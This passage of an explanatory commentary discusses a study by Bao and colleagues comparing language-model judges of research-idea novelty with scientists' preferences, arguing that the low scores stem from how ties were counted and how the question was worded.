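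The biology model was tested only on biology pairs, while the public models were tested on pairs from all four fields, so these scores don't come from identical test sets. However, a single model trained on all four fields scored 62% to 63% on novelty in every field, compared with 47% to 51% for the public models. The scientists' preferences therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn but the public models didn't capture.

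The scores Bao and colleagues report for their language-model judges may depend on how ties were counted. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each idea separately, its ratings identified the more novel idea in only 30% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers explain that such judges give nearly every idea the same middling rating. The low score suggests that ties counted as misses, and giving half a match for each tie would have raised it. When asked directly which of two ideas was more novel, the same model scored 53%. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web, rose from 43% to 61% with the same switch to direct comparison, matching the human figure, but the researchers warn that these direct choices shifted when they reworded the question.

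So the 30% and 43% mostly reflect how the researchers posed the question and scored the answers, and they aren't good evidence that these judges prefer the wrong ideas. If a second specialist in each field had judged even a few hundred of the same pairs, the researchers could have estimated the ceiling for this task instead of borrowing a number from conference reviewers.
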